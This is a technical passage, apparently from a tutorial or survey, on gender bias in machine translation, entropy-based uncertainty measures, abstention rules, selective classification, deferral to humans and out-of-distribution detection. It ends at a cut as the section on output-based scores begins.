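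Six systems, four of them commercial, translated the sentences into up to eight languages. The highest accuracy among the commercial systems was 74.1%, by Microsoft Translator in German. In Italian, none of them exceeded 42.4%. Every system did better when the sentence matched a stereotype, as with a female nurse, than when it contradicted one. When Stanovsky and colleagues put "handsome" before each man's role and "pretty" before each woman's, Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. "Pretty" doesn't indicate who "her" refers to, so the system was probably responding to the word's association with women.

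In all but 240 of WinoMT's sentences, a pronoun is supposed to settle the gender, so a wrong answer means that the system failed to use information it had. Scores on these sentences can't show what a system does with a sentence like "O bir doktor", which doesn't state a gender and so has no correct one to score against. Saunders and Olsen object that even the sentences with a pronoun can be less clear than they look. "The nurse finished his work" seems to describe a male nurse, but after "The technician left early", "his" could refer to the technician.

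### Measuring doubt with 128 translations

A system's probabilities contain more information than its single best translation. If "el mecánico" is only slightly more probable than the feminine form, this becomes visible when the system generates many translations, choosing words at random according to their probabilities. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, generated 128 translations of each sentence this way and measured how much they varied.

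By their standard, an unbiased model should assign a higher probability to the correct form than to the incorrect one when a sentence states the gender. When a sentence leaves the gender open, the model's uncertainty should be higher than on an otherwise identical sentence that states it.

The measures of uncertainty are all forms of entropy, which is zero when every sample is the same and grows as the samples spread out. The simplest is gender entropy, which sorts the translations by the gender of the noun and computes

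H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of translations in group c. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between masculine and feminine gives 1 bit. If 43 of the 128 are feminine, the entropy is 0.92 bits, and if none are, it is zero. Semantic entropy uses the same formula but sorts the translations by meaning, with the help of a second model that judges whether one sentence implies another.

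Both measures put each translation in one group or another, which can miss gender that appears elsewhere in the sentence. In one Russian example, the noun for "courier" was always masculine but the verb was sometimes feminine. Gender entropy was zero. The researchers therefore relied mainly on a third measure, similarity-sensitive entropy, which replaces the groups with a score S(y, y′) between 0 and 1 for how similar two translations are. The surprisal of a translation y is

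I(y) = −log E[S(y, y′)]

where E is the average over the other sampled translations y′, and the entropy is the average surprisal. On the courier sentence it came to 0.65.

The similarity score compares numerical representations of the two sentences, and translations that differ only in gender get similar representations. Suppose half the samples are masculine, half are feminine, and the similarity between the two versions is 0.9. The average similarity is then 0.95, and the entropy, using natural logarithms, is only 0.05. The method therefore raises the similarity to a power, which exaggerates small differences. With a power of 10, the entropy would be 0.39. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tuned the power so that the result followed the variation in the nouns' gender as closely as possible.

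To check the measure, they applied it to sentences that do state the gender. Across 16 combinations of model and language, models with higher gender accuracy also tended to assign lower surprisal to the correct form than to the incorrect one. The rank correlation was −0.84, and a working measure should give a negative correlation. The same check with gender entropy or semantic entropy gave no significant correlation.

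The comparison between clear and ambiguous sentences uses relative entropy:

ΔH = (H_clear − H_ambiguous) / ½(H_clear + H_ambiguous)

A negative ΔH is desirable because the model was less certain when the source left the gender open. The table shows four models' results on WinoMT sentences. OPUS-MT and M2M100 are dedicated translation models, and Tower+ is a language model with 9 billion parameters that also does other tasks. The fourth is a version of OPUS-MT with a correction for gender bias. The ΔH values come from applying the formula to the paper's average entropies, because the values printed for Tower+ appear to be plain differences. Both methods give the same signs.

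| Language | Model | Gender accuracy on clear sentences | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | OPUS-MT | 68.0% | 0.09 |
| | OPUS-MT, debiased | 68.1% | 0.09 |
| | M2M100 | 70.8% | 0.21 |
| | Tower+ | 86.9% | −0.09 |
| French | OPUS-MT | 64.3% | 0.22 |
| | OPUS-MT, debiased | 64.8% | 0.11 |
| | M2M100 | 61.7% | 0.15 |
| | Tower+ | 75.8% | −0.24 |
| Ukrainian | OPUS-MT | 45.3% | −0.10 |
| | OPUS-MT, debiased | 46.1% | −0.08 |
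| | M2M100 | 47.8% | −0.11 |
| | Tower+ | 57.6% | −0.16 |
| Russian | OPUS-MT | 48.6% | −0.07 |
| | OPUS-MT, debiased | 48.4% | 0.08 |
| | M2M100 | 48.5% | −0.22 |
| | Tower+ | 51.4% | −0.14 |

OPUS-MT and M2M100 were much more accurate in Spanish and French than in Ukrainian and Russian. Yet in Spanish and French they were more certain about the ambiguous sentences than about the clear ones, when they should have been less certain. The paper's main finding is that a model can be accurate on clear sentences without being suitably uncertain about ambiguous ones.

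The mechanic example shows how a model can be more certain when it has less information. For Spanish, OPUS-MT's entropy was 0.75 with "he", 1.64 with "she" and 0.74 with "they". Every sample had the masculine noun with "he", and also with "they", which leaves the gender unstated. With "she", which states the gender but conflicts with the stereotype, 43 of the 128 samples were feminine.

Tower+ complicates the main finding. It had the highest gender accuracy and the desired sign in all four languages. It also had the desired sign in the four languages tested with a second dataset, mGeNTE, which isn't built around stereotypes. Staliūnaitė and colleagues take this as a hint that better models are less biased, but still conclude that bias on ambiguous sentences doesn't directly follow performance. Their earlier preprint, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025),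 reached the main finding without testing Tower+. The finding is well supported for the two older models, but the comparison included only one language model, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to language models in general.

A negative ΔH is also weaker evidence than it may seem. For the mechanic in Russian, OPUS-MT's entropy was 0.33 with "he", 0.00 with "she" and 0.37 with "they". The average of the first two is below the third, so ΔH has the desired sign, yet every noun was masculine in all three cases. The samples must have varied in some other way. This may be because "they" leaves the number of people open as well as the gender. Saunders and Olsen found that "they" is overwhelmingly plural in their subtitles and parliamentary debates, so a model may produce a mix of singular and plural wordings. This could also explain part of Tower+'s result. And a model's entropy could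 rise slightly on ambiguous sentences even if it still produced the masculine form nearly every time.

The debiasing method alters OPUS-MT's internal representations of profession words so that neutral ones no longer lean towards one gender. It changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every language, but its effect on ambiguous sentences was larger and less consistent. ΔH halved in French, hardly moved in Spanish and Ukrainian, and changed from the desired sign to the undesired one in Russian.

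Debiasing can replace one default gender with another, as it did in the Ukrainian translations of the mechanic sentence. It raised the number of feminine samples for "she" from 72 to all 128, a clear success. But for "they", the samples went from all masculine to all feminine, and the entropy fell from 2.38 to 2.03. Counting feminine nouns could make this change look like progress. In Spanish, French and Russian, the debiased models still produced only masculine mechanics for "they".

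### Tests of language models

*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tests translation into English, as Prates and colleagues did, using 3,950 items in Turkish, Persian, Finnish, Indonesian, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Each item mentions a man and a woman, then uses a neutral pronoun for one of them, as in "Sally ve Adam rakip. O daha hızlı koşuyor" (Sally and Adam are rivals, and one of them runs faster). GPT-4 and Google Translate both translated the second sentence as "He runs faster". This changes the meaning more seriously than choosing a gender for "O bir doktor" does, because the translation identifies Adam as the faster runner, which the Turkish leaves open.

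When the text did not settle the gender but a stereotype could influence the choice, Google Translate wrote "he" 75.3% of the time and "she" 19.5%. GPT-4 wrote "he" 60.2% of the time and "she" 22.3%. The imbalance varied by topic. In sentences about leadership, "he" was 5.9 times as common as "she" for Google Translate and 4.3 times for GPT-4. The ratios were 4.3 and 3.2 for professional success, and 2.8 and 1.5 for traits associated with women. The paper's abstract gives a range of 4 to 6 times for leadership and professional success, which overstates GPT-4's ratio for success. The systems must have linked leadership and success to men, because every item offers one man and one woman and so the number of men available can't explain the ratios.

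Other items contain a clue that settles the pronoun. If Isabella likes sport and Ali likes music, the one who wants to be a professional athlete is presumably Isabella. GPT-4 got 89.3% of these items right, against 55.5% for Google Translate. But when there was no clue, GPT-4 rarely avoided choosing a gender. It used "one", which Zahraei and Emami count as correct, in only about 2.5% of the stereotype items. They read "they" as referring to both people, but accepting it as singular would raise the figure to at most about 15%. The entropy study found the same pattern in older translation models, which used the available information well but guessed when there was none. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about newer OpenAI models.

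*ConGA* (2026) reports that two models translating from English still default to the masculine, rendering people of unstated gender as men far more often than as women. *ConGA* infers that the models actively apply a masculine-centred heuristic. Counts of finished translations can't establish that, because a model that always chose the more likely form would also produce a large imbalance.

In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's default gender from its use of context. They tested three related 7-billion-parameter language models on English–Italian translation. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model, TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text that includes translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow translation instructions. To measure the use of context, the researchers paired sentences that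 differ only in "he" or "she" and gave credit only if the model got both right. A model that always wrote the masculine form would score about 50% on a balanced test of single sentences but zero on the pairs.

Llama 2 got 13.1% of the pairs right, TowerBase 12.3% and TowerInstruct 36.7%. mBART, an older and smaller translation model, had scored 38.5%. TowerInstruct's accuracy on feminine sentences was 52.0%, compared with 23.3% for Llama 2, but its accuracy on masculine ones was lower, at 72.9% compared with 80.8%. To measure which gender the models choose when the source does not state one, Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they" throughout WinoMT. Instruction training reduced the preference for the masculine form here too. In these models, better use of context came with a weaker masculine default, as it did in Tower+, a later model from the same family.

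Larger systems can still choose a gender that contradicts a pronoun in the source. Manna and colleagues include two examples that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. It translated a housekeeper called "he" in the English sentence as the feminine "la governante", and a farmer called "she" as the masculine "il contadino". Two examples can't show how often this happens.

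## When to abstain, and what it costs in coverage

In the example of 1,000 doctors, 700 of them men, a translation system that had to choose a pronoun made the fewest errors by always writing "he". If the system can decline to choose, the best policy depends on how bad declining is compared with being wrong. C. K. Chow worked out the rule for this decision in two papers on automatic recognition, from 1957 and 1970.

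### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most probable class has probability p, choosing it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Abstaining always costs c. The system should therefore answer only if

1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c

When the two sides are equal, answering and abstaining are equally good.

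With c = 0.2, one wrong answer is as bad as five abstentions, so the system should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. It should not choose a pronoun for "O bir doktor", where "he" has a probability of 70%. Over the 1,000 doctors, the total penalty is 200 for always abstaining and 300 for always writing "he". With c = 0.4, the penalty for abstaining would be 400, so the system should write "he".

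The rule assumes the probabilities are correct. The three-species insect model gave 94% to species A for a photograph of a leaf, so with c = 0.2 it would still answer.

Deciding whether to abstain only requires knowing which side of the threshold a probability is on. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that with c = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. They use this to avoid estimating probabilities, which deep networks often get wrong. Their method trains one yes-or-no classifier per class to determine only whether that class's probability exceeds 1 − c.

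A system has no reason to abstain if the penalty for abstaining, c, is at least 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The top probability is at least 1/K, because K numbers that sum to one can't all be below their average, so the expected penalty for answering is at most 1 − 1/K. This threshold is 0.5 for two classes, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Charoenphakdee and colleagues follow most earlier work in assuming that c is below 0.5, so that the system abstains whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. With ten classes and c = 0.8, the system would answer at 25% confidence.

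Errors can also differ in cost. The system should then work out the expected cost of each possible answer, and abstain if even the cheapest one costs more than c. Imagine a screening program that reports "ill" or "healthy", where a missed illness costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and referring the patient to a doctor costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, reporting "healthy" has an expected cost of 10p and reporting "ill" has an expected cost of 1 − p. The program should report "healthy" when p is below 5%, report "ill" when p is above 50%, and refer everyone in between. In general, if a false alarm costs a and a missed illness costs b, the program should refer the patient when

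c/b < p < 1 − c/a

The cost of abstaining may vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the input, c(x), which would suit a clinic where a referral costs more at night.

Often nobody knows how much harm an error or an abstention would cause. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, and doubt that anyone could sensibly quantify the harm of doing so. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead limits how often the system may abstain, which doesn't require estimates of harm.

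### Coverage and selective risk

A designer who can't price errors may still be able to choose an acceptable error rate, or an acceptable amount of abstention. El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the framework for this in 2010. A selective predictor is a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g(x) is 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers:

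φ = E[g(x)]

Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs:

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

Here ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Usually g compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold. Each threshold gives a coverage and a risk, and plotting these pairs gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident, and those at ranks 6, 9 and 10 are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold removes predictions from the bottom of the list.

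| Predictions kept | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

Withholding two answers cuts the risk from 30% to 12.5%. Withholding two more raises it to 16.7%, because the predictions at ranks 7 and 8 were right and the error at rank 6 remains.

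With only ten predictions this could easily be chance, but it can also happen in large samples. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if the confidence scores have no "inversion zones", which are ranges of confidence where predictions are more accurate, on average, than those above the range. Doku found such zones in a film recommendation dataset, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. On a test where tastes drifted over time, accuracy fell three times as the threshold rose, no better than when the system abstained at random. Having many past ratings evidently doesn't make a prediction reliable if those ratings are out of date. Measures that accounted for recency or for disagreement between models reduced the number of falls to one or two.

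Even with a perfect ranking, abstaining has diminishing returns. Suppose a system answers every input whose chance of error is at most t. If t is lowered slightly, each additional input the system abstains on has a chance of error of about t. Preventing one expected error therefore takes about two more abstentions when t is 50% and about 20 when t is 5%. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) credits Chow's 1970 paper with the general form of this relationship between errors and abstentions.

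A fair comparison of two selective systems has to hold coverage fixed. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

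### A threshold with a bound on the risk

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to try several on labelled examples and keep one with a low enough error rate. But that error rate may be low by luck, and trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method accounts for both. The user supplies a trained classifier, a target risk r*, a small probability δ of missing the target, and m labelled examples not used in training.

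The method sorts the examples by confidence and starts near the middle of the list. It counts the examples above that threshold, n, and the errors among them, e. It then solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k

for b, where k is the number of thresholds it will try. The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate were b. At the solution this probability is tiny, so the true error rate is very likely to be below b. If b is under the target, the method tries a lower threshold to gain coverage, and otherwise a higher one. Each step halves the range that remains, so k is only about log₂ m. Dividing δ by k ensures that the chance of any of the k bounds being wrong is less than δ.

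With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, the method tries 13 thresholds. If 1,000 examples are above a threshold and the classifier gets all of them right, the bound on the error rate is 0.94%. With 500 examples and no errors, it is 1.88%. A very low target therefore requires many labelled examples, however good the classifier is.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ = 0.001 on image classifiers that were already standard in 2017. They used each network's top softmax probability as its confidence, which the literature calls softmax response. The table gives the coverage on separate test images.

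| Target error | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| 10% | no abstention needed | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| 20% | no abstention needed | 77.8% | 86.8% |

The error rate on the test images stayed below the bound in every case. These coverage figures are now dated, since a more accurate network would answer more images at the same target, but they show how much a stricter target can reduce coverage. To get from 10% error to 2% on ImageNet, the system had to abstain on more than half of the images it had been answering.

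Monte Carlo dropout, a more elaborate measure of confidence, runs the same image through the network many times, randomly switching off some units each time, and treats variation in the output as a sign of uncertainty. It performed about the same as softmax response on the two CIFAR datasets but worse on ImageNet, where its error rate at 60% coverage was above 20%, compared with 10% for softmax response. A threshold depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers, so badly calibrated scores can still be useful.

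The guarantee applies only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, so a batch of leaves in an insect sample would void it. It also limits only the average error rate across answered inputs. If 95% of them come from a group with a 1% error rate and 5% from a group with a 20% error rate, the overall error rate is 1.95%, which meets a 2% target.

### Training a network to abstain

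Softmax response adds a threshold to a network that was trained to classify every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argue that a network should do better if its training takes abstention into account. They compare it to an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten. A student who knows the format in advance can concentrate on the five easiest topics.

SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head chooses a class. The selection head produces a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers if that number is above a threshold. For a target coverage γ, these two heads train on the loss

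L = R̂ + λ · max(0, γ − φ̂)²

where R̂ and φ̂ are the selective risk and coverage on the training examples. The second term penalizes the network for answering too few inputs, and λ, which the researchers set to 32, controls the size of the penalty. Without this term the network could reduce its loss by answering only a handful of easy examples.

The third head also predicts the class, but its loss counts every training example, and it is used only during training. Geifman and El-Yaniv added it because a network that ignores some training examples from the start may focus on the wrong ones before it has learned useful features. The total loss gives this head's loss the same weight as the combined loss from the other two heads.

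The table compares error rates on CIFAR-10.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

SelectiveNet was better at every level of coverage below 100%, but it didn't reliably deliver the coverage it had trained for. A network trained for 70% answered 77% of the test images. Softmax response missed by more in the other direction, answering only 60% when the researchers had set its threshold on the training images. The remedy for both is to set the threshold on fresh images, which don't need labels because coverage doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. With n such images, the true coverage is within

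ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 images and δ = 0.05, that is about two percentage points.

### Better selection or a better classifier

Later comparisons cast doubt on SelectiveNet's advantage. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) compared methods at a fixed error rate, and plain softmax response did better than SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10. At a target error of 2%, softmax response classified 75.1% of images and SelectiveNet classified 73.0%. On a dataset of house numbers, SelectiveNet did worse at 2% and 1% error but better at 0.5%.

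Another possibility is that training with an abstention option improves the classifier itself. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) adds an extra "abstain" class during training. On CIFAR-10 at 95% coverage, its error rate was 3.37%, compared with 4.55% for softmax response on a standard network. But its error rate was also lower at full coverage, 6.05% compared with 6.79%, and abstention can't explain that difference because no inputs are rejected at full coverage.

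Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Towards Better Selective Classification*. They kept the networks that had been trained with special selection mechanisms, but used the ordinary classification scores to decide when to abstain. Results improved at every coverage and on every dataset they tried. They conclude that the leading methods succeeded because their classifiers generalized better, not because of the proposed selection mechanisms.

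A later benchmark, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), fits this conclusion. On one of its datasets, at 70% coverage, softmax response had an error rate of 13.0%, SelectiveNet had 12.8%, and SelectiveNet's classifier with softmax response in place of the selection head had 12.7%. The margins of error are about 0.4 points, so the three error rates are practically the same.

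Zhang and colleagues found something similar in language models, and their method separates the two explanations exactly. Let r₀ be the model's error rate before any training in abstention, when it answers everything. At coverage φ, the selective risk is

r = r₀/φ − G_ans − ((1 − φ)/φ) · G_dis

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of questions the model declines to answer that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then withholds 30 answers, 24 of which were wrong. G_dis is 80%, and 16 of the remaining 70 answers are wrong, so the risk is 22.9%. If training also corrects seven of those errors, the risk falls to 12.9%, even though the model is no better at deciding when to abstain.

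The researchers applied this to TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and treats abstentions as neutral. They compared it with the same starting model plus a confidence threshold, using three models and three sets of factual questions. With a simple measure of confidence, 59.5% of the answers the threshold withheld were wrong. With semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, the figure rose to 84.6%, about the same as TruthRL's 84.3%. TruthRL's remaining advantage was a net gain in correct answers, which averaged 5% of the questions answered.

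This suggests training a model purely for accuracy and adding the threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this with a confidence measure fitted to the model's internal activity, and got an average risk 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's at equal coverage. Their method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so the improvement is modest. An operator can also change the threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

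### The gap to a perfect ranking

At best, selection would rank every wrong answer below every right one. The classifier in the ten-prediction example would then make no errors at 70% coverage, instead of having a risk of 14.3%. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) calls the distance between the actual curve and this ideal the selective classification gap. He divides the gap into five sources of error, including label noise that no model could predict, a model's failure to learn the best available rule, and mistakes in ranking. He also examines which interventions can reduce each source.

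Unpredictable noise, which earlier sections called ambiguity, can make the ideal unreachable. For example, suppose a system receives ten copies of "O bir doktor", seven about men and three about women. A perfect ranking would put the three about women at the bottom, but the inputs are identical, so any score computed from the sentence gives all ten the same confidence. The system can either answer all ten with a 30% risk or answer none.

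Rabanser's decomposition also explains why calibration alone can't fix errors in ranking. With two classes, for instance, temperature scaling changes the confidences but not their order, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. Calibration is still useful for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with a fixed penalty for abstaining. To improve the curve itself, a designer needs a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones, or a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

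### Unequal effects on groups

A selective classifier can become more accurate overall while becoming less accurate for some of the people it serves. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this in tests on five datasets. In each one, a feature that doesn't determine the label tends to occur together with it:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature |
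|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | A support device, such as a chest tube |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Mention of Christianity |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Negation words |

Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube, and they are the ones who may not have been diagnosed yet.

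Jones and colleagues measured accuracy for each combination of label and feature as they raised the threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group started below 50% and fell further as the model abstained more. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% to 75% as overall coverage dropped to half, but accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

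The explanation uses the margin, which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Jones and colleagues put confidence on a scale where a 50% probability is zero and an 88% probability is about 1. A threshold of τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. The accuracy of the rest depends on how many are in the right tail, above τ, and how many are in the left tail, below −τ.

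Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33% |

In the last group, most predictions are wrong, and the share of errors is higher in the tails of the distribution than in the middle, so removing the middle raises the error rate. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including bell curves, accuracy rises with the threshold if accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls if it starts lower. The middle group gains from abstention, but less than the top group does, so the gap between them widens.

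They also compared each selective classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but abstained without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. This rules out the explanation that a higher threshold merely preserves an existing disparity.

Jones and colleagues propose reducing the disparity between groups before adding a threshold. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, while group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the average loss of the group where it is currently highest. In models trained with group DRO, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as in the even-handed comparison, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method requires a group label for every training example, and Jones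 and colleagues acknowledge that these labels aren't always available.

The same problem can affect translation. If we add 1,000 engineers, 900 of them men, to the 1,000 doctors, a system that always writes "he" makes 400 errors in 2,000 sentences, or 20%. With c = 0.2, it abstains on the doctors, where its confidence is 70%, but still writes "he" for the engineers, the occupation with the stronger stereotype, where its confidence is 90%. This halves its selective risk to 10%, but it still gets the pronoun wrong for every female engineer.

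Group DRO could help here in principle. If male and female engineers appear in identical sentences and count as separate groups, group DRO would minimize the higher of the two groups' losses by giving "he" and "she" a probability of 50% each. The system would then abstain for any c below 0.5.

### Deferring to a person

Chow's rule treats the cost of abstaining as a fixed number. If abstaining means asking a person, the cost depends on how likely that person is to be right about this particular input. Let h(x) be that probability and k the cost of the person's time, on the scale where an error costs 1. Asking costs k plus the person's expected errors, 1 − h(x), while the model's own answer costs 1 − p(x). The system should therefore defer if

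p(x) < h(x) − k

Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is equally reliable on every input, with c = 1 − h + k.

Suppose k is 0.05 and the model is 70% sure of "he" in "O bir doktor". A professional translator who sees only the same sentence can't do better than 70%, so passing the sentence on would waste the translator's time. Whoever wrote the sentence presumably knows the doctor's gender, and asking them is worthwhile because 70% is less than 95%. A system should also defer some inputs that it would probably get right. If the model is 90% confident and a specialist is right 99% of the time, the system should ask the specialist.

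Researchers who study learning to defer try to estimate both sides of this comparison from data. Doku traces this research to Madras and co-workers, who in 2018 presented deferral as a way to make a person and a model more accurate and fairer together. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed a method that trains the predictor and the deferral rule jointly. Such methods need the human experts' answers as well as the correct labels. The estimates apply to those experts, so a hospital that replaced its specialists with trainees would need new estimates.

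Whether abstention only moves work to someone else, a common objection, depends partly on who would have done the work otherwise. If people were already checking every case, a system that handles some cases and abstains on the rest reduces their load. Doku cites a proposal to sort screening mammograms this way so that clinicians have fewer to read.

By a rough calculation from Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 results, their network would make about 646 errors on 10,000 images if it could not abstain. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images with an error rate of 0.92%, which would mean 72 errors and 2,144 images left for a person. The network would have got about 574 of those wrong, or 27%. A reviewer with a 5% error rate would get 107 wrong, for a combined total of 179 errors, compared with 500 if the same reviewer labelled all 10,000 images alone. Under these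 assumptions, the combination makes fewer errors than either the network or the reviewer alone, and the reviewer does about a fifth of the work. The benefit would be smaller if the images that are hard for the network are also hard for people, and it would disappear if the reviewer got more than 27% of the remaining images wrong.

The objection is stronger when coverage is low. With a 2% error target on ImageNet, the ResNet-50 network abstained on about three-quarters of the images, leaving them for someone else to classify.

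Abstaining can also withhold correct answers. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested rules for deferring in automated job interviews. Under one rule, the system deferred unless it reached the same recommendation on three differently worded versions of an answer. Among 216 test responses, this rule withheld 11 recommendations that the system would otherwise have made, and 10 of them agreed with the reference judgment. A reviewer would have had to check 11 cases to correct at most one. The interview answers were synthetic and the reference judgments were made with AI assistance, so the study can't show how well human recruiters would have handled the deferred cases.

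Abstaining may also harm the person whose case the system declines to decide. A loan applicant may face a delay, or get no decision at all if nobody reviews the deferred applications. Rabanser shows that an operator can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while its accuracy stays high. A lender could, for example, make its model report artificially low confidence for applicants the lender would rather not serve. His defence combines an audit of the model's calibration with cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use.

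## Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for a confidence threshold would not hold if a sample of insects also contained leaves. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to catch such inputs. It computes a score s(x) for each input x. The system accepts the input as familiar if the score is at least some threshold τ, and flags it otherwise.

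In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) sort detectors by when the extra work takes place. Some change the classifier's training. Others leave the classifier unchanged but need statistics from its training data. The simplest need only the trained classifier and the new input.

### How to measure a detector

The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector gives a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input a higher suspicion score than a random in-distribution (ID) input. Suppose three ID photographs get scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD photographs get 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD photograph has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5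 means that the detector usually gives the ID input the higher score.

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but an operator has to pick one. FPR@95 sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, and reports the share of OOD inputs that pass with them. Lower is better. (The letters stand for "false positive rate", because this convention treats "familiar" as the positive result.)

Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the usefulness of a flag depends heavily on it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and a detector has an FPR@95 of 60%. It flags 40 of the OOD inputs and 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, which is 495. Only 40 of the 535 flags are right, or about 7%.

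| OOD inputs among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 89% |

A better detector would not help much at this threshold. Even if it caught all 100 OOD inputs, the 495 false flags would remain and only 17% of flags would be right. Letting 99% of familiar inputs pass would cut the false flags to 99, but the detector would then miss more OOD inputs. Researchers often run tests that are closer to the last row of the table. Gupta and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark for using equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which they consider an inflated scenario.

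Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over many thresholds. In one test, 4.5% of the inputs were news stories on subjects the classifier had not learned. The AUROC was 0.92, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.56.

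### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence as its score:

s(x) = maxₖ pₖ

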